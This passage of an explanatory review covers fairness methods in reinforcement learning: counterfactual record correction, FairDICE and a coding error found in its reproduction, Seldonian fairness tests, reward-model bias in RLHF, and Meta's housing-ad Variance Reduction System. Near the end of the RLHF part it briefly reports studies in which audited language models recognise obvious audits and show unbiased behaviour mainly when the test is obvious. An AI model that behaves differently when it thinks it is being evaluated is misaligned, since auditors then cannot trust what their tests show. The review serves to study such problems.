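Wang and colleagues' algorithm replaces each recorded state with a list of estimates, one for each group the person could have belonged to. Suppose that in week one, patients in group A report an average pain score of 6 and patients in group B an average of 5. A patient in B reports 4, one point below B's average, so the algorithm estimates that they would have reported 5 in A. It replaces the 4 with the pair (5, 4). A patient in A who reports 5 gets the same pair, so the policy must treat the two patients alike.

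In later weeks, the estimate for group A is

actual score − expected score in B + expected score in A.

Suppose the patient gets a live call, after which the average score is 0.8 times the previous one in B, and 0.8 times the previous one plus 0.5 in A. In B, the previous score of 4 gives an expected score of 3.2, but the patient reports 3.0, which is 0.2 lower. In A, the previous estimate of 5 gives an expected score of 4.5, and subtracting the same 0.2 gives a new estimate of 4.3. Each week's calculation starts from the previous week's reported and estimated scores, so it includes the way early differences carry over, which a method that corrected each week separately would miss.

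The algorithm also replaces each reward with the average of the rewards estimated for the two groups, weighted by group size. Any offline algorithm can then learn from the new records. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy using only the corrected records is counterfactually fair if the estimates are exact. They also bound the reward lost through estimation errors and limited data, but the bound is loose for long-term planning. Its two main terms contain 1/(1 − γ)³, so raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies them by a thousand.

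The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the past decisions and their results. This assumption holds for PowerED, where software made the decisions from recorded information, but not for a bank whose loan officers relied on unrecorded interviews. The method also assumes *additivity*, meaning that a patient who scored 0.2 below the expected score in B would also have scored 0.2 below the expected score in A.

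The policy's only input is the pair of scores, but the software needs the patient's group to calculate them. A lender using this method would treat an applicant from group B like an applicant from group A with a different score. In the United States, that could carry the same legal risk as setting separate cut-offs by race.

### Matching ranks instead of points

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) replaced additivity with a weaker assumption. Its method keeps a person's rank the same across groups, rather than their distance from the group average. Suppose that after a certain score and treatment, the next scores are spread evenly between 2 and 6 in group A and between 3 and 5 in group B. A patient in B who scores 4.5 scores higher than 75% of comparable patients in B, and the same rank in A corresponds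 to a score of 5. The additive method would give 4.5, because the average is 4 in both groups.

Rank matching requires that a single hidden quantity, such as the severity of the pain, explains the remaining differences between comparable patients, and that more of it always means a higher score in both groups. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bounds on unfairness and lost reward generally tighten with more data if the estimated scores become more accurate. The method takes more computation because it has to estimate the full distribution of scores, not just the average.

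In simulations that violated additivity, rank matching was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random. It earned less reward than policies that used group membership or ignored it. When additivity held, it performed about as well as methods designed for that case.

Zhang and colleagues also applied both methods to the records of 207 PowerED patients. The table shows the estimated share of decisions that would change if the patient belonged to another group.

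| Method | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute included | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| Attribute deleted | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| Additive correction | 14% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| Rank matching | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Deleting the attribute removed most of the measured unfairness. Rank matching reduced it further for education, ethnicity and age, but for sex it did slightly worse than deletion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex had little connection with the pain scores, so estimation errors outweighed the benefit of rank matching.

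These percentages depend on counterfactuals that Zhang and colleagues estimated with their own rank-matching procedure, which may favour their method. The 2025 study used a different model to estimate the counterfactuals, and in that study the additive correction did better than deletion for ethnicity, at 16% compared with 21%. In the 2026 study, it did no better than deletion.

The trial data are also of little use for measuring how much reward a fairness correction loses. Every trained policy had an estimated total reward between 57.2 and 57.5, and choosing calls at random earned about 57.0, so a correction could hardly lower the reward much.

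*PyCFRL* (2025) provides the additive method as a Python library. When data are scarce, the library can divide the records into five parts and correct each part with a model trained on the other four, which reduces overfitting.

### Can anyone know the counterfactual?

Nobody can observe what a patient would have reported as a member of another group, and more records of the same kind would not reveal it. In the example where scores range from 2 to 6 in A and from 3 to 5 in B, suppose that whatever raises a score in B lowers it in A. The patient in B who scored 4.5 would then have scored 3 in A instead of 5. Both accounts fit the recorded scores perfectly, so only knowledge from outside the data, such as how people experience and report pain, can justify choosing one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning about counterfactuals often depends on strong assumptions.

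It is also unclear what changing someone's race would mean. Race is related to family, neighbourhood, language and how other people treat someone. It might not make sense to speak of the same patient after changing all of these, but a comparison that changed none of them would leave out most of the effects of race. Both methods avoid this problem by treating race as a single variable that comes before everything else in the model.

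An engineer can use the correction without accepting the counterfactual interpretation. Rank matching gives the same decision to people who have had the same treatments and hold the same rank within their own groups. Whether that is fair depends on why the groups differ. If Hispanic patients under-report their pain, the correction directs counsellors to people who need them. But if older patients are in more pain, correcting for age would give them no more help than younger patients of the same rank. The method therefore fits best when a group difference comes from biased measurement rather than a difference in need.

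### Maximising welfare from stored records

Even after correcting the records, designers must decide how much each group should gain. In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a policy on fixed data to maximise a welfare function. They developed the method for competing objectives, such as a robot's speed and energy use, but each objective can also represent the benefit to one group.

The worked example can be adapted to a bank with two loan programmes. The first gives an average benefit of 1 in group A and 4 in group B, and the second gives 3 in A and 1 in B. Nash welfare, the sum of the logarithms of the benefits, is highest when the bank uses the first programme 58% of the time, which gives A 1.83 and B 2.75. The weight on each group is then 1 divided by its benefit, or 0.55 for A and 0.36 for B. If those weights were fixed from the start, both programmes would score 2.0, and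 training could produce any mixture of them. FairDICE avoids this by learning the weights and the policy together.

It also subtracts β times a penalty for departing from the recorded decisions. If the bank had used the first programme 70% of the time, setting β = 1 would raise the best share from 58% to 66%.

FairDICE then learns by imitating the recorded decisions, giving more weight to the better ones. With the penalty from the worked example, a decision has the weight

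max(0, 1 + e/β),

where e estimates how much better the decision was than the average for that situation, using the learned group weights. Suppose one decision has e = 0.5 and another has e = −0.5. With β = 10, their weights are 1.05 and 0.95, so the policy almost copies the records. With β = 0.1, the weights are 6 and 0, so it ignores the worse decision completely.

Kim and colleagues tested FairDICE in a small simulated building with a goal in each of three rooms, using 300 runs of an agent that moved at random. A policy trained for the highest total reward mostly went to the nearest goal, while FairDICE reached all three about equally often. Jain's index of evenness rose from 0.50 to 0.996, and the total reward fell by only 5%. On simulated robots, they reported that FairDICE matched or beat the best results from an extensive search over fixed weights, and that the choice of β made little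 difference.

### An error in the code

Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, tried to reproduce these results. They could not match the results of the building experiment from its published description alone. Using the original code, which Kim and colleagues sent them, they confirmed that FairDICE learns a balanced policy from random data and that β controls how closely the policy follows the records.

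A programming error invalidated the robot results. The program multiplied every decision's weight by every term in the batch and added up the results, when it should have multiplied each weight only by the term for the same decision. The error gave all decisions the same weight, so FairDICE was just copying the recorded behaviour, which explains why β had seemed not to matter. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error and planned a revision, which had not appeared by early May 2026.

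After Adema and colleagues fixed the code, the results depended heavily on β. Most values produced policies worse than simple copying. A value near 0.1 often worked, but there was no clear pattern across the tasks. When they tuned β, the corrected method clearly beat copying on one of the robot datasets and was about as good on most of the others. They tuned it by running many policies in the simulator. A bank could not do that without trying the policies on people, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

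Adema and colleagues also built a test closer to social policy, in which a government divides one unit of benefit at each step among five overlapping groups, which contain 100 people. The government chooses from seven random ways of dividing the unit, and each person receives the sum of their groups' shares. Groups that have received more than average get more favourable options later, so an early advantage grows. FairDICE came close to a fair policy when it learned from random decisions, but failed when it learned from a government that had always favoured the first group.

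Biased records also led to worse results in the three-room building. When 80% of the recorded visits went to one goal, Jain's index peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced records. FairDICE is therefore most promising when there are many groups and the records contain plenty of decisions that helped each one. Unlike the counterfactual methods, it does not need to know a person's group when it makes a decision. But FairDICE did worst on the kind of records a bank would have if its officers rarely lent to B.

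### Testing a policy before release

Neither approach guarantees that the finished policy is fair. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a way to limit the risk, which they named *Seldonian* after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure g that is above zero when a policy behaves unacceptably, and chooses a tolerated probability of failure δ. The algorithm must satisfy

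P(g(policy it returns) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm splits the records into two parts and uses the first to find a candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test. It then uses the second to calculate a cautious upper bound on g. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found" and the bank keeps its current policy, which is safe only if that policy is acceptable.

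The guarantee does not hold if the bank keeps testing new candidates on the same records until one passes. With δ = 5%, an unfair candidate passes at most 5% of the time, but if nearly all the candidates were unfair, most of the policies that passed could still be unfair.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on several kinds of learning, including ordinary prediction and reinforcement learning. In the prediction test, which used records of 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. The reinforcement-learning version adjusts insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward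 penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

In the insulin experiment, the new policy had to be no worse than the old one on a chosen measure of harm. A bank could apply this rule to each group's benefit separately, which would rule out both levelling down and harmful loans to B.

### How many records does a small group need?

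Suppose the bank requires B's approval rate to be no more than 10 percentage points below A's, with δ = 5%. The bank can run a candidate policy on old applications to see whom the policy would approve. In the test records, the policy approves 60% of the 9,000 applicants from A and 57% of the 1,000 from B.

*Hoeffding's inequality* gives a margin of error for an average of n independent values between 0 and 1. If the bank allows a 2.5% chance of error for each group, the margin is

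√(ln(1/0.025) / 2n).

The margin is 1.4 points for A and 4.3 for B. The largest plausible gap is 3 + 1.4 + 4.3 = 8.7 points, so the policy passes. With only 500 applicants from B, B's margin would be 6.1 points and the policy would fail. Passing requires at least 595 test records from B, or about 2,800 if the measured gap were 6 points instead of 3.

A t-test, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve, would need only about 140 records from B for a gap of 3 points. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*, because the assumption is reasonable but not exactly true.

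The bank needs many more records if it wants to compare loans repaid instead of approvals. The records show repayment only for approved applicants, so the bank has to use importance weights. In the earlier example, each approval in B has a weight of 5, so the weighted results range from 0 to 5. The required number of records rises with the square of that range.

| What the bank tests | Largest weight | Test records needed from B |
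|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 1 | 595 |
| Repaid loan, one decision | 5 | about 15,000 |
| Repaid loans, two decisions (scaled from 0 to 1) | 25 | about 370,000 |

Over ten decisions the largest weight is nearly 10 million, so this bound is useless for long sequences. Better bounds would help, but they cannot make up for the shortage of approvals in B.

### RobinHood and a less cautious alternative

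*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) applied the Seldonian approach to fairness in bandit problems. Users of its algorithm, RobinHood, can choose several definitions of fairness or write their own. In tests on a tutoring system, German credit records and predictions of reoffending, RobinHood produced fair policies that performed about as well as those from other bandit algorithms. Because it treats lending as a bandit problem, its guarantee does not cover the effect of a loan on the borrower's next application.

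A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published RobinHood, objected that the work relied too heavily on the word "fair". RobinHood's guarantee applies to whatever statistic the user chooses. If a bank chooses equal approval rates, RobinHood can return a policy that meets this requirement but makes loans that damage B's credit scores.

Guo and colleagues criticise RobinHood for being hard to use with large datasets and too cautious. The caution comes from the margins added to the measured gap. In the lending example, with 1,000 test records from B, the two margins total 5.7 points, so the measured gap must be below 4.3 points to meet a 10-point limit.

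Their own algorithm uses adjustable multipliers to keep the gap in reward within a limit. The designer can set the limit at the gap under the old policy, so that training aims not to widen it. The algorithm estimates results under the new policy by combining a model's predictions with importance weights. Suppose the model gives a patient a 50% chance of collecting a prescription after a morning reminder. The new policy always sends reminders in the morning, while the old one did so half the time, so a recorded morning reminder has a weight of 2. If the patient collected the prescription, the estimate is 0.5 + 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5. Single estimates can be above 1, but the average over many patients is accurate if either the model or the weights are correct.

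In experiments on the prescription data and on classification datasets, the method reduced the gap while keeping overall performance competitive. It can also level down, which means narrowing the gap by making the better-off group worse off. The algorithm multiplies rewards by 1 − m in the better-off group and by 1 + m in the worse-off group, where m is the net multiplier. When m is above 1, the weight on the better-off group's rewards is negative, so lowering those rewards improves the algorithm's objective. Guo and colleagues warn that this may be undesirable, and a designer can prevent it by capping the multipliers at 1.

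Guo and colleagues prove that training converges, but not that the final policy stays within the limit for new patients. A bank could get both benefits by training a candidate policy with their method and then applying a Seldonian test to records it had set aside. If the test fails because B has too few records, the bank can collect more by approving extra applicants and test again.

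## Language models trained on human preferences

A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time. Developers turn such a model into a chatbot partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, the state is the conversation so far, the action is an answer, and the reward is a score meant to predict human approval. A chatbot can treat a group unfairly by giving its members worse answers or repeating stereotypes about them.

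### From comparisons to a chatbot

Training begins with people reading two answers to the same question and choosing the better one. A *reward model*, usually a modified language model, then learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. Finally, the language model writes many answers, and an algorithm such as PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Most reward models assume that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y with probability

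e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y)),

where r is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

A group can be disadvantaged from the first step, when people rate the model's answers, if few of its members are raters. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) report in *Rejected Dialects* that outsiders can seldom tell who rated the answers, and that African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, is rare in the preference data. The choice of raters matters because people disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two large projects in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

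At the second step, the reward model merges everyone's choices. If 80% of choices favour X, the reward is the same whether every rater leans towards X or a fifth of the raters always want Y. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the shared reward must miss a group's own preferences by at least a certain amount, which is larger for smaller groups and for those with more distinctive preferences. They tested this with two groups of raters simulated by the language model GPT-4. The last column below weights each group's accuracy by its size.

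| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Overall accuracy is still 69%, the same as with equal groups, so an engineer who looked only at that figure would miss the problem.

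A reward model can pick up bias from its raters and also from the language model it starts from, which has already learned from a large body of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces biases in open reward models to this pretraining.

### How four to one becomes a million to one

The third step can magnify a small difference in scores. Training maximises the average score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In the best solution, each answer's probability is proportional to

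(its probability under the original model) × e^(r/β).

Suppose 80% of raters prefer X and 20% prefer Y. The reward model fits this by scoring X higher than Y by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the penalty strength β determines how likely the trained model is to give Y.

| Penalty strength β | Odds of X to Y | Share of answers that are Y |
|---|---|---|
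| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1 | about one in a million |

With a penalty of β = 0.1, the language model no longer gives the minority's answer, even though the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the language model always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51%.

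A strong penalty preserves the raters' proportions only if the original model had no preference. If the original model gave X 90% of the time, then even at β = 1 the odds become 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, and Y's share falls below 3%. If it gave X only 10% of the time, X ends up with 31%, even though most raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the original model almost never gives one of the answers and training cannot restore it. A small β weakens the original model's influence but magnifies the majority's lead, so no single setting solves both problems.

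Before preference training, language models often seem to favor one answer heavily over another. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small language models, the original model usually gave one answer almost all of the probability. They suspect that this is partly because the answers differ in length. If each word has a 50% chance given the words before it, an answer with ten extra words is about a thousand times less likely.

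Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for improbable answers, equal to minus the logarithm of an answer's probability. The best solution makes each answer's probability proportional to e^r, which gives exactly an 80 to 20 split. In practice the bonus also rewarded gibberish, so they restricted it to answers that are plausible under the original model. On the language model Llama-2-7B with β = 1, the mismatch between the reward model's preferences and the language model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. With β = 0.1 it fell only from 1.53 to 1.33.

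Matching how often raters prefer each answer is sensible for matters of taste, but a chatbot should not give a false answer 20% of the time because 20% of raters prefer it. The method also relies on the reward model, so it cannot help a minority whose preferences that model has learned incorrectly.

### Testing reward models for bias

Developers can test a reward model before using it in training. Mire and colleagues took 1,843 questions from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the questions and answers into African American Language using rules that speakers had checked, then ran 17 reward models on both versions.

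All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translations, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured the answer that gave the PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The reward models also scored the translated answers lower than the originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. All 17 models still favoured a reply in mainstream English when the question was in African American Language. If dialect alone lowers a score by 0.5, training in the third step with β = 0.1 reduces the probability of the dialect version relative to the mainstream one by a factor of e⁵, or about 150.

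The evidence from human-written text is much weaker. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test was unusual because the tweets did not answer any question. But speakers had rated text produced by some of the translation rules as only moderately natural, so part of the penalty in the main experiment may be for odd wording.

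In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) also found that the direction of the bias varies. Reward models gave higher scores to single words found only in African American Language, but when a full reasoning problem was written in the dialect, the penalty depended on the task and the model. Recent language models, including GPT-5.5, still reasoned worse when the same problem was in the dialect. Yang found differences at every stage of training, so correcting the reward model would probably not remove them all.

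An average score can hide a reward model's biases. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models for stereotyping and analysed five leading reward models in depth. The five tended to favour the less stereotyped sentence in pairs about race or religion, and the more stereotyped one in pairs about gender or occupation. The test has 1,054 pairs of the first kind and 1,069 of the second, so a reward model that avoided the stereotype in 60% of the first and 40% of the second would score about 50% overall and look neutral.

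A good benchmark score was little guarantee that a model would avoid stereotypes. Across 24 models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with more avoidance of racial stereotypes (0.56) but somewhat less avoidance of gender stereotypes (−0.37). Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that results can depend on wording. Changing the instructions raised one reward model's accuracy on a set of moral questions from 39% to almost 100%.

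Reward models for images have similar problems. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the person in an image predicted its score, and that using these scores to optimise an image generator changed who appeared in its pictures.

Testing the finished chatbot is harder. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five language models, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, though the method did detect disparities they had planted. But the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, and the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) warns that obvious tests may bring out the unbiased behaviour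 taught in training, while less obvious requests, closer to real use, can bring back the old bias. An engineer should therefore hide the comparison inside ordinary-looking tasks and shuffle the candidates' order.

### Fairness limits on the reward model

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) corrects the reward model during training. Its method, FARO, limits the gaps between groups and enforces those limits with adjustable multipliers, as in constrained policy training. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer a rater preferred. FARO has three versions.

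| Version | What must be nearly equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The average of p |
| Equalised odds | The average of p, separately for pairs the reward model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly |
| Counterfactual fairness | The average of p among people who share a permitted attribute, such as age |

These names can mislead, because all three versions concern how well the reward model predicts each group's choices, and the third does not estimate what would have happened to the same person in another group. Like other limits on gaps between groups, they can be met by levelling down, here by predicting the better-served group's choices less well, although the rest of the training objective discourages this.

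FARO compares every other group with one reference group. With nine groups, this takes 8 comparisons instead of the 36 needed for every pair. If two groups are each within 0.05 of the reference group, they can differ from each other by at most 0.10.

Choi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the remaining gap exceeds the limit by no more than the sum of three terms. The first reflects imperfect optimisation, the second shrinks with more rounds of training, and the third shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons in the smallest group. Halving the third term therefore requires four times as many comparisons from that group. The proof assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, so the bound is only a guide in practice.

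According to a second theorem, a fairer reward model produces a language model at least as fair as ordinary training would, apart from a small error. The proof assumes that a smaller gap in the reward always produces a smaller gap in the language model's behaviour, which need not be true. Suppose p is 0.7 for every comparison in A, while in B it is 0.95 for half of them and 0.45 for the rest. Both groups average 0.7, so demographic parity holds. With β = 0.1 and an original model with no preference, the trained model would give the preferred answer almost every time in A but only 56% of the time in B. If p were instead 0.65 throughout B, the reward model would violate parity, yet the trained model would give the preferred answer more than 99% of the time in both groups.

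FARO was trained on PRISM, a collection of preferences grouped by social and demographic attributes. The main test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text does not identify who did something, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score for these questions measures how far the wrong answers follow stereotypes.

| Language model | Original bias | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
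|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, by more than half for one combination and by 5% to 12% under equalised odds. Accuracy on these questions changed by −1.3 to +4.4 percentage points. In a second test, each language model wrote ten answers and FARO picked one. The equalised-odds version cut the average toxicity of Gemma's answers by 81% compared with answers taken directly from the model. No version cut toxicity by more than about 9% for the other two models.

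Choi and colleagues compared FARO with the original language models but not with an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM data rather than the limits. In both tests the reward model chose among answers, so they do not show what happens after a language model trains on its scores. A developer should repeat the bias test after the third step.

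### Training for the group that is worst off

Chakraborty and colleagues give each group its own reward model and train the language model with max-min, the welfare function that counts only the worst-off group. Their algorithm doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats. It sorted all the simulated raters correctly after four rounds. Then, at each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and uses PPO to raise that score.

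GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the original language model, judging by each group's preferences. In one dataset, the model trained the ordinary way, with ten majority raters for each minority rater, won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's, so training had made it worse for the minority. The max-min model won 57.5% and 60%. However, it appears to have learned from equal numbers of majority and minority raters. A model trained the ordinary way on equal numbers won 56% and 52%, so max-min's advantage is smaller in this fairer comparison. Each test also used only 50 questions.

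Max-min can misidentify the worst-off group because preference comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged but makes that group look better off, so the algorithm may never choose it. A developer can reduce this problem by measuring each group's gain over the original model.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on *direct preference optimisation*, which adjusts the language model from the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. The method adds the user's group to the question and gives more weight to groups whose preferences the model predicts badly. If we ignore group size, each round multiplies a group's weight by e^(step size × loss). If the losses stay at 0.9 for group B and 0.5 for group A, and the step size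 is 0.5, B's share of the weight rises from 50% to 55% after one round and to 88% after ten.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries, compared with the same training without the weights. The two countries that began in the worst position, apparently Egypt and Japan, had more data than India or China, so correcting for sample size alone would have missed the problem. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little when groups are balanced and equally easy to learn, and that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance. They suggest a setting that mixes worst-case and average performance, but leave open how to choose it.

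*MPO* (2025) shows that max-min training generalises the older method of maximising a weighted sum of several rewards. It also notes that both methods have practical limitations.

### One model for everyone, or one that adapts?

Suppose group A gets a benefit of 1 from answer X and nothing from Y, while group B gets the reverse. If A is larger, maximising the total benefit gives everyone X. Max-min gives each answer half the time, so both groups average 0.5, even if B is only 1% of users. A model that knows who is asking can give each group its preferred answer, so both get 1. Adapting to the user is clearly better when people want different things, such as short or detailed answers.

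But an adaptive model can stereotype its users. In the five-country experiment, the training data marked the most popular answer in each country as correct, so anyone who disagreed with most of their compatriots was again in the minority. Optimisation makes this worse. If 60% of people in a country prefer X, a model that initially gives X half the time would, after training with β = 0.1, give it to 98% of users from that country.

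Not everyone wants a chatbot to imitate their speech. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. A reward model that favours replies in standard English may therefore match what some of these users want, though it should still interpret their questions as accurately as anyone else's.

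A reasonable compromise is to keep accuracy and safety the same for everyone and let users choose the style. A model can also learn from a person's own choices, as the sorting step in max-min training does, without guessing the person's race or nationality. The resulting clusters may not match legally protected groups, so a developer would still need to check results for those groups separately.

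### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers often base rewards on answers that a program can check, such as whether the final number is correct. This removes the need for raters and a reward model, but its effect on social bias is uncertain because the evidence is indirect. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) notes that research on this kind of training has focused on average performance, with little attention to what happens when instructions give the model a different persona.

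*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that such training can turn abstentions into confident answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, so models may learn to guess. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, a model with this habit might guess from stereotypes. A developer could test this prediction by running BBQ before and after training.

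Speakers of less common languages face a more direct problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek, cites evidence that models trained with rewards from an answer-checking program drift back to reasoning in their dominant language. In one small model, rewarding only accuracy eliminated consistent use of the intended language, and adding a reward for consistency restored it with no loss of accuracy. The checking program can also be biased. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, so 1.000 means one thousand, and a checker marked five of six correct answers in this format as wrong.

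## A deployed system and its outside audit: housing ads at Meta

Researchers have tested most of the methods described so far only in simulation or on old records. But in January 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began using reinforcement learning to influence who sees housing adverts in the United States. It had agreed to do this after the federal government sued it for discrimination. Outside researchers have since tested the system by buying their own adverts.

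### How neutral targeting can produce an unequal audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but an auction decides which people in that audience see the advert. Each time someone is about to reach an advertising slot, Meta's software calculates a total value for every advert aimed at that person and shows the one with the highest. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the total value is

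bid × estimated action rate + quality score,

where the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to all adults in a city and bids 10 for each click, and the advert has a quality score of 0.10. The software predicts a 3% chance of a click from each man and a 2% chance from each woman. The advert is worth 10 × 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.40 when shown to a man and 0.30 when shown to a woman. If the best competing advert is worth 0.35 for both, the software shows the landlord's advert to every man and no women. Real predictions vary from person to person, so the result would be less extreme, but a small average difference can still skew the audience.

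Competition can have the same effect even if men and women are equally likely to click. If other companies bid more to reach women, so that the best competing advert is worth 0.45 when the viewer is a woman, women still don't see the advert for the flat.

Meta acknowledges that differences in interest can reflect inequality, and gives the example of women who express less interest in physics careers because they have fewer role models in the field. The auction can also keep a wrong prediction of low interest from being corrected, because people who never see an advert cannot click on it.

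### The complaint and the settlement

The case began in August 2018, when an official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint about Facebook's targeting options and its delivery of housing adverts. The following March, Facebook settled a separate lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups, and agreed to restrict targeting. Housing advertisers can no longer select people by sex, age or ZIP code, and any area they choose must have a radius of at least 15 miles. These rules limit advertisers' choices but not the auction, and researchers found that delivery could favour certain groups even when targeting was very broad.

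The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the complaint alleged that Meta fed information related to users' sex and race into the algorithms that predict which adverts are relevant to them, and that, as a result, the people who saw a housing advert differed by sex and race from the people eligible to see it. Meta denied any wrongdoing and settled at once, so no court ruled on whether its advert delivery was illegal.

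The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a system to reduce these differences and to report on it to an outside reviewer every four months. Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, and stopped offering housing advertisers Special Ad Audiences, a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. Facebook had designed the tool to ignore age, gender and ZIP code, but an audit cited in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that its audiences were still biased, as one would expect if other features can stand in for the missing ones.

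### Measuring the audience

Meta called its new system the *Variance Reduction System* (VRS). It counts *impressions*, where one impression is one showing of an advert to one person. A group's *delivery ratio* is its share of the advert's impressions. Its *eligible ratio* is its share of all the impressions, for any advert, that people in the target audience received over the previous 30 days. *Variance*, which here is not the statistical quantity of that name, is

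½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

where the sum runs over the groups. If the eligible ratios are 0.5 for men and 0.5 for women, and the delivery ratios are 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Moving 10% of the impressions from women to men would reduce it to zero.

The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who see more adverts. If a target audience contains 100 men who each saw 300 adverts last month and 100 women who each saw 200, the eligible ratio is 60% for men. An advert that gives men 60% of its impressions has zero variance, even though half the audience is women. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that a target ratio should not depend on earlier delivery. But a platform cannot show many adverts to people who rarely log in, so some adjustment for use is hard to avoid.

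### How the controller works

VRS influences who sees an advert by changing its bid. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues describe the policy they built at Meta, which they call a controller, in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Each time a housing advert could appear to someone, the controller makes a decision using a list of numbers that summarises the person's past activity, and whether each group has so far received too few or too many of the advert's impressions. It does not receive the person's sex or race, or how large the shortfall or excess is.

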